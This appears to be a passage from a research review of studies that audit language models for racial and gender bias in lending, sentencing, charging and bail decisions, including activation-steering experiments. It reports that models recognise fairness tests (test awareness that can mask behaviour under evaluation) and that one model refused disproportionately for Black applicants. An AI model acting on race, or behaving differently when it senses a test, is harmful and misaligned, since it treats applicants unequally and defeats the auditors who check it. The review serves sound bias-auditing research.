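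The monthly payment on a loan of P dollars over 360 months at a monthly rate r is P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−360). At an annual rate of 5.41% this is about $1,878, and at 5.88% about $1,977. The difference of $99 a month adds up to about $35,700 over 30 years. A borrower who sells the house or refinances sooner would pay less of this difference. The total does not discount later payments or account for applicants who get no loan.

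### Eight models and two less obvious signals of race

The researchers repeated the test on seven other models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, all of which were available in April 2024.

| Model | Share of all applications approved | Approval gap for Black applicants (points) | Extra interest for Black applicants (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | −1.1 | 19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80% | −9.8 | 24 |
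| Llama 3 8B | 100% | none | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | −0.3 (not significant) | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 58% | −31.9 | 47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 86% | −8.3 | 37 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% | +0.3 (not significant) | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 91% | −8.5 | 35 |

All eight models charged Black applicants more, but three showed no significant approval gap. Two of the three were Llama models, which approved almost everyone and so had little room for a gap. The third, GPT-4, refused 13% of applications, at the same rate for both races. Its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, had a large gap, so a newer model is not necessarily fairer.

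Claude 3 Opus often declined to answer. Even after ten attempts, it gave a usable reply for only 74% of the versions with a Black applicant, compared with nearly 100% of those with a white applicant. The refusals typically expressed discomfort with making a recommendation that included race as a factor. Even if well meant, this is also unequal treatment, because an automated system might hold up a Black applicant's file while an identical white applicant's went through.

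On average across the models, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval, and about 22 points higher to get the same interest rate. The approval figure can mislead as a measure of harm because it also depends on how strongly a model responds to credit scores. Claude 3 Sonnet's approval gap of 1.1 points is equivalent to roughly 75 credit-score points because the score barely affected its approvals. The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had an approval gap almost thirty times as large, but it is equivalent to only about 67 credit-score points.

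Gaps can also change over time. When Bowen and colleagues reran the GPT-4 Turbo test in July 2024, three months after the original, the approval gap had grown from 8.5 to 13.5 points and the rate gap from 35 to 44 basis points. They could not tell whether OpenAI had changed something or the model's output had varied by chance. A lender that uses a model hosted by its developer and audits it only once may therefore be relying on a figure that no longer holds.

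A real lender probably wouldn't state an applicant's race in a prompt, so the researchers also tried two proxies. One was names that more than 80% of people in an earlier survey had perceived as Black or as white. GPT-4 Turbo approved applicants with Black names 1.3 percentage points less often and set their interest rates 10 basis points higher. These gaps were 15% and 29% as large as those for stated race and, like those, were larger at low credit scores.

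In the other experiment, the prompt named the applicant's city, which was either the one with the highest share of Black residents in the state or the one with the lowest. Applicants from the city with the higher share paid 6 basis points more, while the difference in approvals was too small to distinguish from chance. This average includes some states where the city was a very weak signal of race. In Montana, the two cities were Great Falls, where 1.2% of residents are Black, and Bozeman, where 0.6% are. In Georgia, they were Stonecrest, at 92%, and Alpharetta, at 10%.

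Names and cities also carry information other than race. A name may suggest social class, and house prices may be more likely to fall in one city than in another. These two tests are therefore weaker evidence that race itself changed the decision, but they are closer to what happens when a bank's chatbot receives a customer's name and address.

### Comparison with lenders' rates and late payments

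To test whether a model that reacts to race can still judge risk well, Bowen and colleagues matched 1,000 approved loans from 2022 with Freddie Mac records, which list the borrower's true credit score and whether payments were later more than 30 days overdue. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to price these loans without telling it any borrower's race.

The model's rates predicted late payment better than the real lenders' rates did. A rise of one standard deviation in the model's rate was associated with a 5.9-point higher chance of late payment, compared with 2.7 points for the same rise in the lender's rate spread (the gap between the loan's rate and a benchmark). But the model's rate added nothing significant once the researchers controlled for credit score, so a lender who already has the score would learn little from the model's rate about who will pay late.

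The researchers then compared Black borrowers with the rest, before and after accounting for credit score, debt-to-income and loan-to-value.

| | Extra interest for Black borrowers, before accounting for risk | After accounting for risk |
|---|---|---|
| Real lenders | 15 basis points | 3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, not told race | 30 basis points | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, told race | 68 basis points | 43 |

Only the 43 in the last row is clearly different from zero after accounting for risk. When the model was not given a borrower's race, it charged Black borrowers more on average because their recorded risk was higher, much as the lenders did. When it was given race, it added a large surcharge that recorded risk did not explain.

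Bowen and colleagues also argue that the surcharge would not maximise a lender's profit, because Black borrowers in the sample were not significantly more likely to pay late. The evidence for this is thin, because the estimated difference in late payment was 1.1 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Black borrowers might have paid late noticeably more or less often. The sample also has selective labels, because it contains only loans that a lender approved. The case against the surcharge doesn't depend on profit, though, since a lender who charged it would be treating people differently because of race.

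### Choosing between two people

In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between two candidates. In twelve scenarios the chosen person gained something, such as a mortgage, a promotion or a university place. In twelve others the chosen person lost out, for example by being laid off, getting the harsher sentence or having a post removed.

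The two candidates had different documents, so Rozado ran each comparison twice and swapped the gender or ethnicity labels the second time. If a model picked the stronger document both times, each label won once, so only a preference for a label could make one win more often overall.

For favourable outcomes, the models chose the woman in 56.4% of almost 24,000 decisions. Removing the line that stated gender, but leaving the names, lowered this to 54.1%. For unfavourable outcomes, they chose the man slightly more often, in 51.3% of decisions. Ethnicity had much less effect. The models chose white candidates very slightly less often for favourable outcomes, and this difference disappeared when only names signalled ethnicity. For unfavourable outcomes, no model treated the ethnic groups significantly differently.

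A candidate's place in the prompt had a larger effect than any of these. In the gender experiment, the models chose the first-listed person for 57.2% of favourable outcomes. A lender who pasted applications into a prompt in alphabetical order would favour people whose surnames come early in the alphabet, which could advantage some ethnic groups because surnames vary by ethnicity. If an audit always listed the white applicant first, the effect of position would look like racial bias.

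These figures do not apply directly to lending, where approving one applicant usually does not require refusing another. A forced choice between two people can also reveal a slight preference that would not change a yes-or-no decision about either of them.

### Newer models and other signals

The models in Bowen and colleagues' test are more than two years old. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current ones: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They presented each of twelve fictional credit files under 40 names that suggested a race and gender. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, approved or refused it, and in a separate test ranked four applications. The researchers did the same for hiring and emergency patients.

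They found no racial or gender difference in loan approvals that they could distinguish from chance. Applicants with Black names got credit ratings 0.045 points higher on the five-point scale than those with white names. This difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the 36 planned comparisons, one or two of which would be expected to look significant by chance. As in Rozado's test, being listed first improved a candidate's rank about as much as the largest demographic effect, or more.

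This is encouraging, but it doesn't overturn the earlier findings. Vohra and Ravikiran signalled race only through names, which had small effects even on GPT-4 Turbo. With only twelve credit files, they may also have had few borderline cases, where Bowen and colleagues found the widest gaps. The ranking test was less sensitive in lending than in hiring and could have missed a modest penalty.

Gao and colleagues' hiring test shows a similar change between generations of models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the only one of 14 models to significantly favour white-sounding names. The other 13, from 2024 to 2026, either favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points, or showed no significant difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 2023 version also had by far the widest gap in the mortgage test.

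A third recent test suggests the opposite. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and made a second version of each, set in a mostly white neighbourhood. The prompt never mentioned the applicant's race, but it gave the neighbourhood's average income and its percentage of minority residents. The two neighbourhoods were in the same metropolitan area and within ten percentage points of each other on a measure of relative income. The researchers ran 8,373 pairs through four small open models, all built on models from 2024.

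Three of the four models refused applications significantly more often when the neighbourhood was a minority one. Llama 3.1 8B had the widest gap, an average of 12 percentage points across the five states and three groups tested. In New York, it refused 54.7% of applications for Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% of the same applications for white neighbourhoods. Mistral 7B had almost no gap.

The models also had to give reasons for a refusal, chosen from the standard list that lenders use. Even when a model refused both versions, the reasons often differed:

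- Llama 3.1 8B cited inadequate collateral for 39.7% of refused applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and for 25.4% of the same applications in white neighbourhoods, though the loan-to-value ratio had not changed.
- A version of Llama adapted for finance cited credit history more often for several minority neighbourhoods, though the prompt said nothing about anyone's credit history.
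- Mistral 7B gave the reason "Other" for 51.3% of refused applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and for 7.7% of their counterparts.

American lenders must give specific reasons for rejecting applicants, so that the applicants can correct a mistake or improve their chances next time. The reason "Other" doesn't help them do either. An auditor who compared only approval rates would have found Mistral 7B close to perfect.

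These results probably overstate what a bank would see. Real lenders had refused all of the original applications, so the sample consists of weak or borderline cases. The prompts lacked credit scores and savings, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues also used a prompt format that most of the models had not been trained on.

Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black-sounding names more than any other model in Gao and colleagues' hiring test, but it had the largest gap against minority neighbourhoods in the mortgage test. The tests differ in both the task and the signal of race, so either could explain the reversal. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues, who found across 14.8 million prompts that different signals of the same group had only partly overlapping effects on models'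 answers, and that the size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on the signal used. A lender who has tested a model with names therefore still needs to test it with addresses.

Small mistakes in design can also create a gap or hide one. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their hiring prompts, candidates with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but this was because the schedule had assigned Black names to weaker applications. With names spread evenly, the gap shrank to 0.01. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, identify a subtler error. Some auditors measure random noise by the difference between two runs of the same prompt, then compare it with the spread between the best- and worst-treated of six groups. The highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers, so the spread looks about 2.25 times as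 large as the noise even if the model treats all six groups alike.

### Effects that paired tests miss

The most important gap in paired testing is that it cannot detect racial differences that come from applicants' finances, because both applications in a pair list the same finances. In Bowen and colleagues' data, GPT-4 Turbo charged Black borrowers 30 basis points more on average even when the applications did not state race, mostly because of their credit scores and debts. Whether this difference is fair depends on whether those figures predict repayment equally well for Black and white borrowers, and whether a less harmful rule would work as well. These are questions about disparate impact, and answering them requires data on repayment.

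The tests also differ greatly from real lending. The models received a dozen lines of figures or a short profile and answered at once, with no bank statements, follow-up questions or loan officer. A person reviewing the model's recommendation might correct a biased refusal or accept it. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" shrank the gaps considerably, so a bank's prompt could produce quite different results from a researcher's.

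Equal decisions do not prove that a model ignores race. In a mortgage test with paired names, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found that a model made equal decisions but still represented race internally.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed five models sets of four identical applications under names of four different races, and later asked what the request had been for. The models always chose a test of fairness when given a list of possible purposes, and gave that answer 89% of the time when they had to reply in their own words. They also ranked all four candidates equally every time, which looks fair but may only show that they detected identical applications. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood.

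A model is less likely to recognize a fairness test when it sees one application at a time, as in Bowen and colleagues' experiment. After judging a single application in which only a name signaled race, none of the models Vohra and Ravikiran tested volunteered that it was a fairness test. A current model might well recognize the test from an explicit line such as "Race: Black", since real mortgage software has no reason to include one. Stating race explicitly isolates its effect most cleanly, but it may therefore be the method least likely to show how a new model treats ordinary applicants.

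## Paired criminal cases that differ in one personal detail

Researchers test language models with pairs of criminal cases that differ in one detail about the defendant, victim or judge, and usually ask the model for a charge, verdict or sentence. Few of these experiments cover bail, so most of their findings apply to bail hearings only by analogy.

### Prison terms with 65 details changed

The largest experiment comes from China. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) produced 177,100 versions of the facts in 1,100 real criminal judgments by changing one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, and leaving the rest alone. They then submitted each version separately and compared the prison terms, in months, that the models chose.

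The researchers changed 65 kinds of detail, which they call labels. Some labels describe the defendant or victim, such as sex, ethnicity, wealth or sexual orientation. Others describe the proceedings, such as the judge's age, the level of the court or whether the court broadcast the trial online. For some labels, they left out crimes where the detail might be legally relevant, as a defendant's occupation might be in a bribery case.

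Their first measure, inconsistency, is the share of cases in which the sentence changes when the detail changes. This happened in roughly one case in six with the models' randomness set to its minimum. (Hu and colleagues give the average as both "over 15%" and "around 18%".) Some of these changes are noise, because a model can answer the same prompt differently even at that setting.

The second measure, bias, requires the changes to lean in one direction. For each label, the researchers estimated

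ln(sentence + 1) = case constant + α × changed detail + remainder

The case constant serves the same purpose as the loan fixed effect in Bowen and colleagues' mortgage test, and α shows roughly by what proportion the sentence changes with the detail. The 65 labels have 161 possible values, and one value of each label is the reference, which leaves 96 comparisons. If none of the details mattered, about ten of the 96 would pass a 10% significance test by chance. Hu and colleagues therefore calculated, for each model, the probability of getting at least as many significant results by chance. For 14 of 15 models, chance was not a plausible explanation for the number of significant results.

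This count shows how widespread the effects are, but not how large. A defendant's wealth significantly affected the sentence in 10 of 13 models, and a victim's age in only one. Models that responded to sex generally gave women shorter terms, and those that responded to household registration gave defendants with rural registration longer ones. Earlier research found both patterns in human decisions, so the models may have learned them from court records. But some models also responded to sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments rarely mention.

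Two of the most biased labels were the level of the court and the "compulsory measure", a Chinese legal term for restraints before trial such as arrest or release on bail. A model may infer the seriousness of the crime from these labels, since higher courts usually hear more serious cases. If so, a decision to hold someone before trial could affect the sentence a model later recommends, even when the facts of the crime are the same.

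The third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, compares how far the model's sentences are from the real judge's for different groups. Suppose a judge would give a man and a woman 150 months each, and the model gives him 100 and her 200. The model is biased, but it is wrong by 50 months both times, so its inaccuracy is balanced. Again, 14 of 15 models failed. This measure treats the real sentence as correct even if the judge was biased. Across all groups, the models' sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average and were generally harsher.

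More accurate models tended to show more bias, as expected if they had learned real sentencing patterns, including prejudices. Models with more random answers had fewer significant biases, probably because noise hides them, so making a model more random would not make it fairer. Newer and larger models were no fairer. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason before answering, but a DeepSeek model that did was not clearly fairer.

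### Charging memos on real police reports

Pulvino and colleagues expected to find racial bias in prosecution memos written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They took 20 police reports from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City about arrests for shoplifting or drug offences. In each report they varied the suspect's name, using 15 typically Black and 15 typically white male names, and also stated his race. For each version, the model wrote a memo and gave a score out of 100, with scores above 50 favouring charges. They repeated each request 30 times.

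Race made almost no difference to the scores. White suspects scored about 0.45 points higher, which is very slightly closer to prosecution, but this could easily be chance. The margin of error is less than a point, so even a modest penalty for Black suspects would have shown up in this test.

The model did favour prosecution in general. To see whether legal problems would change its mind, the researchers added a flaw to a copy of each report. Some flaws were minor inconsistencies, while the most severe were fatal to the case, such as an unconstitutional search. The researchers also varied the length of the prompt and whether the user was a prosecutor or a defence lawyer. The published estimates imply roughly these average scores:

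| Prompt | No added flaw | Severe flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Short, from a prosecutor | 88 | 60 |
| Short, from a defence lawyer | 85 | 70 |
| Detailed, from a prosecutor | 80 | 49 |
| Detailed, from a defence lawyer | 74 | 39 |

With a short prompt, the model still leaned towards charges in cases that a prosecutor should probably drop. Minor and moderate flaws lowered the score by six points at most. In one memo for a defence lawyer, the model predicted charges for cocaine possession even though it noted that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine.

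The defence figures are weaker evidence of a tilt than they look. Pulvino and colleagues designed those prompts to reveal what a defence lawyer should expect the prosecutor to do, so a high score may be a realistic forecast rather than advice to prosecute. The short and detailed prompts also offered different choices, since only the detailed one mentioned sending the suspect to a diversion program instead of court. No human prosecutors scored the same reports, so it is hard to say how far 80 is from normal practice. The weak response to severe flaws is the more serious finding because it doesn't depend on a comparison with human prosecutors.

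A model that leans towards prosecution can also have a disparate impact even if it ignores race, because a group that police arrest more often will receive more of the unnecessary charges.

### Dialect as a proxy for race

California requires prosecutors to make some charging decisions without seeing the suspect's race. But a file with race removed may still quote the suspect, and the way people speak can reveal their race. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested whether dialect affects language models' decisions about people. They used tweets in African American English and in standard American English. Some were pairs with the same meaning, such as two versions of a remark about waking from a bad dream.

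The researchers told the models that the writer of a tweet was on trial for an unspecified crime, gave the tweet as the only evidence, and compared the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted" as the next word. The models preferred conviction for 68.7% of the tweets in African American English and 62.1% of those in standard English. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models that the writer had committed first-degree murder and had them choose between life in prison and death. The models chose death for 27.7% of the tweets in African American English and 22.8% of those in standard English.

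A tweet about a dream is not evidence of a crime, and the models could not answer that there was no evidence. The percentages therefore show that the models associate dialect with guilt, but they do not estimate how many more people a model would convict in court. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with errors, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not explain the results.

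When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated them only with positive traits. Training on human feedback improved what models said openly about race but did not clearly change how they responded to dialect. A developer who tested only prompts with the word "Black" would have missed the bias based on dialect.

These results are dated, since the newest model in the experiment was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Researchers have since tested newer models for dialect bias, but by having them rate writers instead of give verdicts. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) covers 19 models from nine organisations, all of which rated writers of African American English as less educated and their texts as less professional. They also rated the texts as more likely to express anger, though the difference was significant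 in only nine models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), the bias grew when a model saw both versions of a text together. Naming the dialect often made it worse, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that models become more positive when race is explicit. Newer models are clearly still prejudiced, but it is unknown whether this would change their verdicts.

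What a defendant says can affect a model's judgment, as can how they say it. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter* (2026), 20 models acted as jurors in 500 invented American cases, with and without a statement from the defendant. The statement usually made no difference. But one GPT-4o mini juror that had voted to acquit became harsher after reading an expression of regret, citing the defendant's "position of privilege and manner". A change of verdict would clearly be an error if only the defendant's dialect had changed, but it is not clearly one here, because remorse can look like a confession.

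### Victims, doctors and expert witnesses

People tend to think better of someone's character after that person has been the victim of a crime, which psychologists call the virtuous victim effect. They also let prestige affect unrelated judgments, which is a halo effect. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models from 2025 for both effects, running each short story ten times.

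In both versions of one story, a student lends a classmate her iPad, but the classmate breaks it in only one of them. The models rated the student 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when she was a victim, although the damage is not evidence about her character. In a comparable experiment with people, ratings rose by 0.5 points.

Liu also compared two women who were sexually assaulted, only one of whom had first consented to intimacy. People in the human experiment rated that woman's character about 0.9 points lower, and Liu reports no such penalty in the models. But only the two ChatGPT models gave usable ratings of both women, and they gave each woman 9 out of 9. Because ratings at the maximum could hide a difference, this is weak evidence that the models treat the women equally.

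The halo effects were mostly smaller in the models than in people. DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor who stole from patients about a year more in prison than a receptionist who did the same, compared with eight months more in human studies. In three other models the gap was about three months or less, and some gave the doctor more time and some gave less. Claude Sonnet 4 would not answer. In another story, an expert testified about a defendant's mental state. Changing the expert's university from Yale to Ohio State raised the models' rated likelihood of a death sentence by 0.1 to 0.6 points out of 10, compared with 1.5 points in people.

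Liu found that the death-sentence ratings behind these averages ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10, so a defendant's result could depend much more on the run than on where the expert worked. With that much variation, ten runs are too few to measure a half-point difference reliably.

### Following precedent and treating people fairly

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared a model with real judges on the same case. It reused an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn, in which 31 American federal judges decided an invented appeal based on a real war crimes trial. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal. The precedent, an earlier ruling on the same legal question, supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it. The defendant's later conduct was supposed to be irrelevant to the legal question.

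The judges were significantly more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic man, and precedent had no significant effect on them. GPT-4o followed precedent and showed no significant response to sympathy. When precedent supported the conviction of the sympathetic man, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, while 40% of the judges did. Law students in a follow-up study by Spamann and Klöhn behaved more like GPT-4o than like the judges.

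The model was strict only by comparison, since the published estimates imply that it still upheld about three quarters of the convictions when precedent called for reversal. Posner and Saran suggest that it may have learned that appeal courts usually uphold decisions. Upholding convictions by default favours the prosecution, as did the default in the charging memos.

Newer models varied more. Most still resembled the students, but Llama 4 Scout and one setting of GPT-4.1 favoured the sympathetic defendant, and one setting of Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the unsympathetic one. Posner and Saran think GPT-4o may have missed the cues because it read summaries of the longest documents, but this seems unlikely because they say the cues were in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

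Applying the law strictly helps prevent disparate treatment. The unsympathetic defendant also had a different nationality from the sympathetic one, so a judge who considered only the law could not have favoured either nationality. Sympathy is generally a risky guide because people may feel it more easily for defendants who resemble them.

Posner and Saran argue that experienced judges sometimes depart from a rule because following it would produce a bad result, and that nobody would prefer students to them. They conclude that if GPT-4o decides like a student, it is probably the worse judge. This argument assumes the judges' departures were wise, but the experiment was designed so that sympathy should not count. Judges also upheld the sympathetic man's conviction more often when precedent opposed it than when precedent supported it, which looks more like noise in a small sample than good judgment.

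Posner and Saran discuss a 2018 study of bail in New York by Kleinberg and others. The law there told judges to consider only the risk of flight. A statistical model that considered only that risk could have cut jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime, partly because many judges also weighed the seriousness of the charge and public safety. Following the law more strictly would have kept people out of jail in New York, but most states tell judges to weigh several factors and give no formula for doing so. Following a rule strictly also doesn't correct inequality in the rule itself, such as when it counts prior arrests where policing is uneven.

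### Bail decisions checked for logic

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked a model to make bail decisions and tested whether they followed a rule of logic. If two defendants differ only in that one has a worse record, that defendant should not get a more favourable decision. This test doesn't require knowing which decisions were correct, so it avoids the problem of selective labels.

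The researchers took 1,560 defendants from ProPublica's Broward County data and wrote ten variants of each, five with a better record and five with a worse one. They switched the charge between misdemeanour and felony or changed the number of earlier offences. GPT-3.5 Turbo reasoned in writing and answered whether the person should be released on bail.

The answers broke the rule for 78 defendants, or 5%. Most of these cases involved an undecided answer, and only ten were reversals between yes and no. In three of the ten, the model refused bail to the original defendant but granted it to the paired defendant with a worse record.

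A model could pass this test and still be unfair. A model that refused bail to everyone would pass, and so would one that required Black defendants to have cleaner records than other defendants, as long as it ranked records correctly within each race. Fluri and colleagues did not mention race in the prompt or vary it.

The prompt was also very short. It gave the defendant's sex, age, charge and three counts of past offences, while a judge would want to know whether the person had missed court before, had a home and a job, and could pay. Fluri and colleagues think the model was so consistent because the prompt contained so few facts. They also tested an older, smaller language model on longer case descriptions from the European Court of Human Rights. When that model had found no violation, rewording the most influential fact reversed its decision half the time.

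Critics can fairly object that short, invented files are weak evidence about real hearings, but it is unclear whether they make bias look larger or smaller. With little other information, a model may give too much weight to a dialect or a job title, as in the trial by tweet. A full file reduces the influence of any one detail but contains more proxies for personal traits. In experiments with real documents, Hu and colleagues found widespread effects using Chinese judgments, while Pulvino and colleagues found almost none from race using American police reports.

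The kind of decision matters more than the length of the file. A sentence punishes a proven crime, while bail is meant to bring an unconvicted person back to court. Being a doctor has no bearing on whether a defendant stole, but it may be a good reason to expect the defendant to return for trial. Wealth should not lengthen a sentence, yet a judge who ignores it may set bail that a poor defendant cannot pay. A model that failed Hu and colleagues' test on wealth might therefore be using a legitimate fact if it were deciding bail, and a model that passed might be leaving that fact out.

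Direct evidence on bail is scarce. Steging and Zbiegień cite two Indian projects that use language models to predict bail outcomes, but predicting outcomes does not show whether changing a defendant's caste, religion or name would change the prediction. None of the experiments described here changed a defendant's race and then asked for a bail decision.

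## Race inside the model in mortgage decisions

A paired test shows what a model decides but not how it reaches the decision. Researchers with a copy of the model can also read the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and change them to see whether the decision changes. Researchers have done this for mortgages in two papers. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, by Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann of the Bank of England, reports equal approvals for Black and white applicants, while Cook and Kazinnik found that models charged Black applicants more. In both papers, the models represented race internally.

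### Finding a direction for race

A language model splits its prompt into tokens (words and parts of words) and represents each one as a long list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these lists, called the model's internal activations, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The last token's list reflects the whole application, and the model uses it to choose an answer. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, has 18 layers and 2,048 numbers per list (Nguyen and Tan, 2025, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*).

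Researchers study how a layer represents race by giving the model pairs of prompts that differ only in race and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Averaging the differences over many pairs cancels most of the effects specific to one name or application. Researchers call this average a direction because adding it to any of the layer's activations shifts them the way changing the race in a prompt does on average.

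Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (4, 7) for applications with white names and (4.1, 7) for the same applications with Black names. The direction is the difference between these averages, (0.1, 0). In steering, researchers add this direction to the model's activations. Adding it once to a white applicant's activations imitates the average effect of changing the name. Adding it 40 times to the white average gives (8, 7), far beyond the average for either group.

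They can also remove the information by setting the first number to zero or to the midpoint, 4.05, for everyone. Karvonen and Marks (2025) used the midpoint method in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* because zeroing the race and gender directions left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

### Equal approvals, unequal effects of steering

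Tripathy and Buckmann wrote 1,500 pairs of invented applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. The researchers limited their main model, Gemma-3-12B, to answering A (approve) or B (deny) by blocking every other token.

Gemma approved 27.27% of the applicants with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10. A yes-or-no answer could hide a slight preference, so the researchers also compared how strongly the model favoured one answer over the other. They again found no significant racial difference.

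The average difference between the model's activations for the Black and white versions grew from a length of nearly zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies race and then suppresses it as a safeguard, but there may be simpler explanations. The difference was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers it grew roughly in proportion to the activations as a whole. Models of this kind also rescale their activations just before answering, which could account for much of the final drop. The race signal is still real, since pairs of names from the same racial group produced a much smaller difference.

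The researchers then steered Gemma on 100 of the pairs, using this formula at one layer at a time:

new activations = old activations + strength × average (Black − white) difference

The strength went up to 40, and a minus sign reversed the push.

| Applicants before steering | Push | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White names, approved (32) | Towards Black | Almost all refused at strength 40 in layers 18 to 24 |
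| Black names, approved (31) | Towards white | Little change |
| White names, refused | Towards Black | Little change |
| Black names, refused | Towards white | Little change |

The effect clearly differed between the two groups. Comparing approved white applicants with refused Black applicants is not quite fair, because the refused applicants included people with very low credit scores, whose refusals may be harder to overturn. The table's first two rows are a better comparison, because both groups start with approvals and the pushes are equally large. However, the paper's text appears to mislabel the second group as refused, which makes this result less certain.

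That row matters because a large enough disturbance can cause refusals unrelated to race. When Nguyen and Tan removed 500 random dimensions from the activations of Gemma 2B, it rejected every university applicant. If an equally large push towards white left Black applicants approved, general damage is a poor explanation for the refusals of white applicants.

Two other models also approved applicants with Black and white names equally but responded differently to steering. In Qwen2.5-14B the asymmetry was reversed, and approvals of Black applicants were the easiest to overturn. Llama 3.1 8B gave no reliable result because, at the layers where steering had an effect, it put less than half of its probability on the two permitted answers and so had largely stopped answering the question. The asymmetry therefore seems specific to the model, and Gemma's result doesn't show that language models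 in general treat being Black as a reason to deny a loan.

Tripathy and Buckmann also took the race direction from layer 46 and added it at layer 24, where a strength of only 10 overturned all 32 approvals of white applicants. They argue that the late direction must therefore carry information relevant to the decision. However, the late direction is also much longer, so a strength of 10 is a larger push than it would be with a shorter direction.

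### Higher interest rates for Black applicants

Cook and Kazinnik simulated 197 mortgage applicants whose incomes, debts and credit scores had roughly the same averages and correlations as those in real applications from 2019. They presented each applicant to five open models from 2024, both as Black and as white, and asked what interest rate to offer. A short prompt gave only race and credit score, while a full application added income, loan amount and the two standard debt ratios. Another version replaced the statement of race with the applicant's university, either Howard, a historically Black university, or Brigham Young, where less than 1% of students identify as Black.

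The first three columns of figures show how many more basis points the models charged Black applicants. The last column shows the average size of the gap, whichever group it favoured, before and after the researchers tried to correct it inside the model.

| Model | Short prompt, race stated | Full application, race stated | Full application, university only | Full application, race stated: before and after correction |
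|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 4 | 6.5 → 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 16 | 32.4 → 9.5 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 | 1 | 14.0 → 3.9 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 12 | 23.5 → 12.8 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 12 | 17.6 → 12.0 |

For comparison, Cook and Kazinnik cite Popick (2022), which found that human lenders charged minority borrowers 6.5 basis points more after controlling for similar financial facts. Four of the five models showed a larger gap when the full application stated race. Adding financial facts shrank the gap in two models, widened it in two and reversed it in Command R.

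To trace race inside the models, the researchers wrote pairs of sentences such as "A Black man with good credit applied for a loan" and the same sentence with "white". They extracted the main pattern in the differences and measured how closely each layer's activations matched it. In Mistral, the pattern for approvals was concentrated in the last few of its 32 layers. For interest rates, it also appeared strongly in very early layers, so the model may handle race differently when it sets rates.

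The university's name also produced a sharp response along the race direction, and Cook and Kazinnik conclude that the model treats it as a sign of race. That is plausible, but Brigham Young University is also closely tied to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so the comparison mixes race with religion.

The correction added or subtracted a small multiple of the race direction at each layer. It reduced the gap by about a third on average across models and prompts, and by 72% in the best case. Cook and Kazinnik chose the multiple that worked best on the same 197 applicants they report results for, so the reduction would probably be smaller for new applicants.

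A more serious obstacle to using this method in a bank is that the researchers changed the activations for only one racial group. A lender doing the same would have to know each applicant's race and process the two groups differently, which looks like disparate treatment. In one example with Mistral and the short prompt, the correction closed the gap by raising white applicants' rates to match Black applicants' rates, without lowering anyone's rate.

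According to the paper's abstract, the correction does not impair the model's performance. The main text contains no separate test of this, and the improved accuracy it mentions is a smaller racial gap. It is therefore unclear whether the corrected rates would track an applicant's risk as closely as the uncorrected ones.

Karvonen and Marks did test for side effects, but in hiring rather than mortgage decisions. They shifted the model's internal representations of race and gender to the midpoint for every candidate, which didn't require knowing a candidate's group. This reduced gaps in interview rates from as much as about 11 percentage points to less than 2.5. On a general knowledge test, three models lost between 0.1 and 1.1 points, while Gemma-3-12B lost 3.7.

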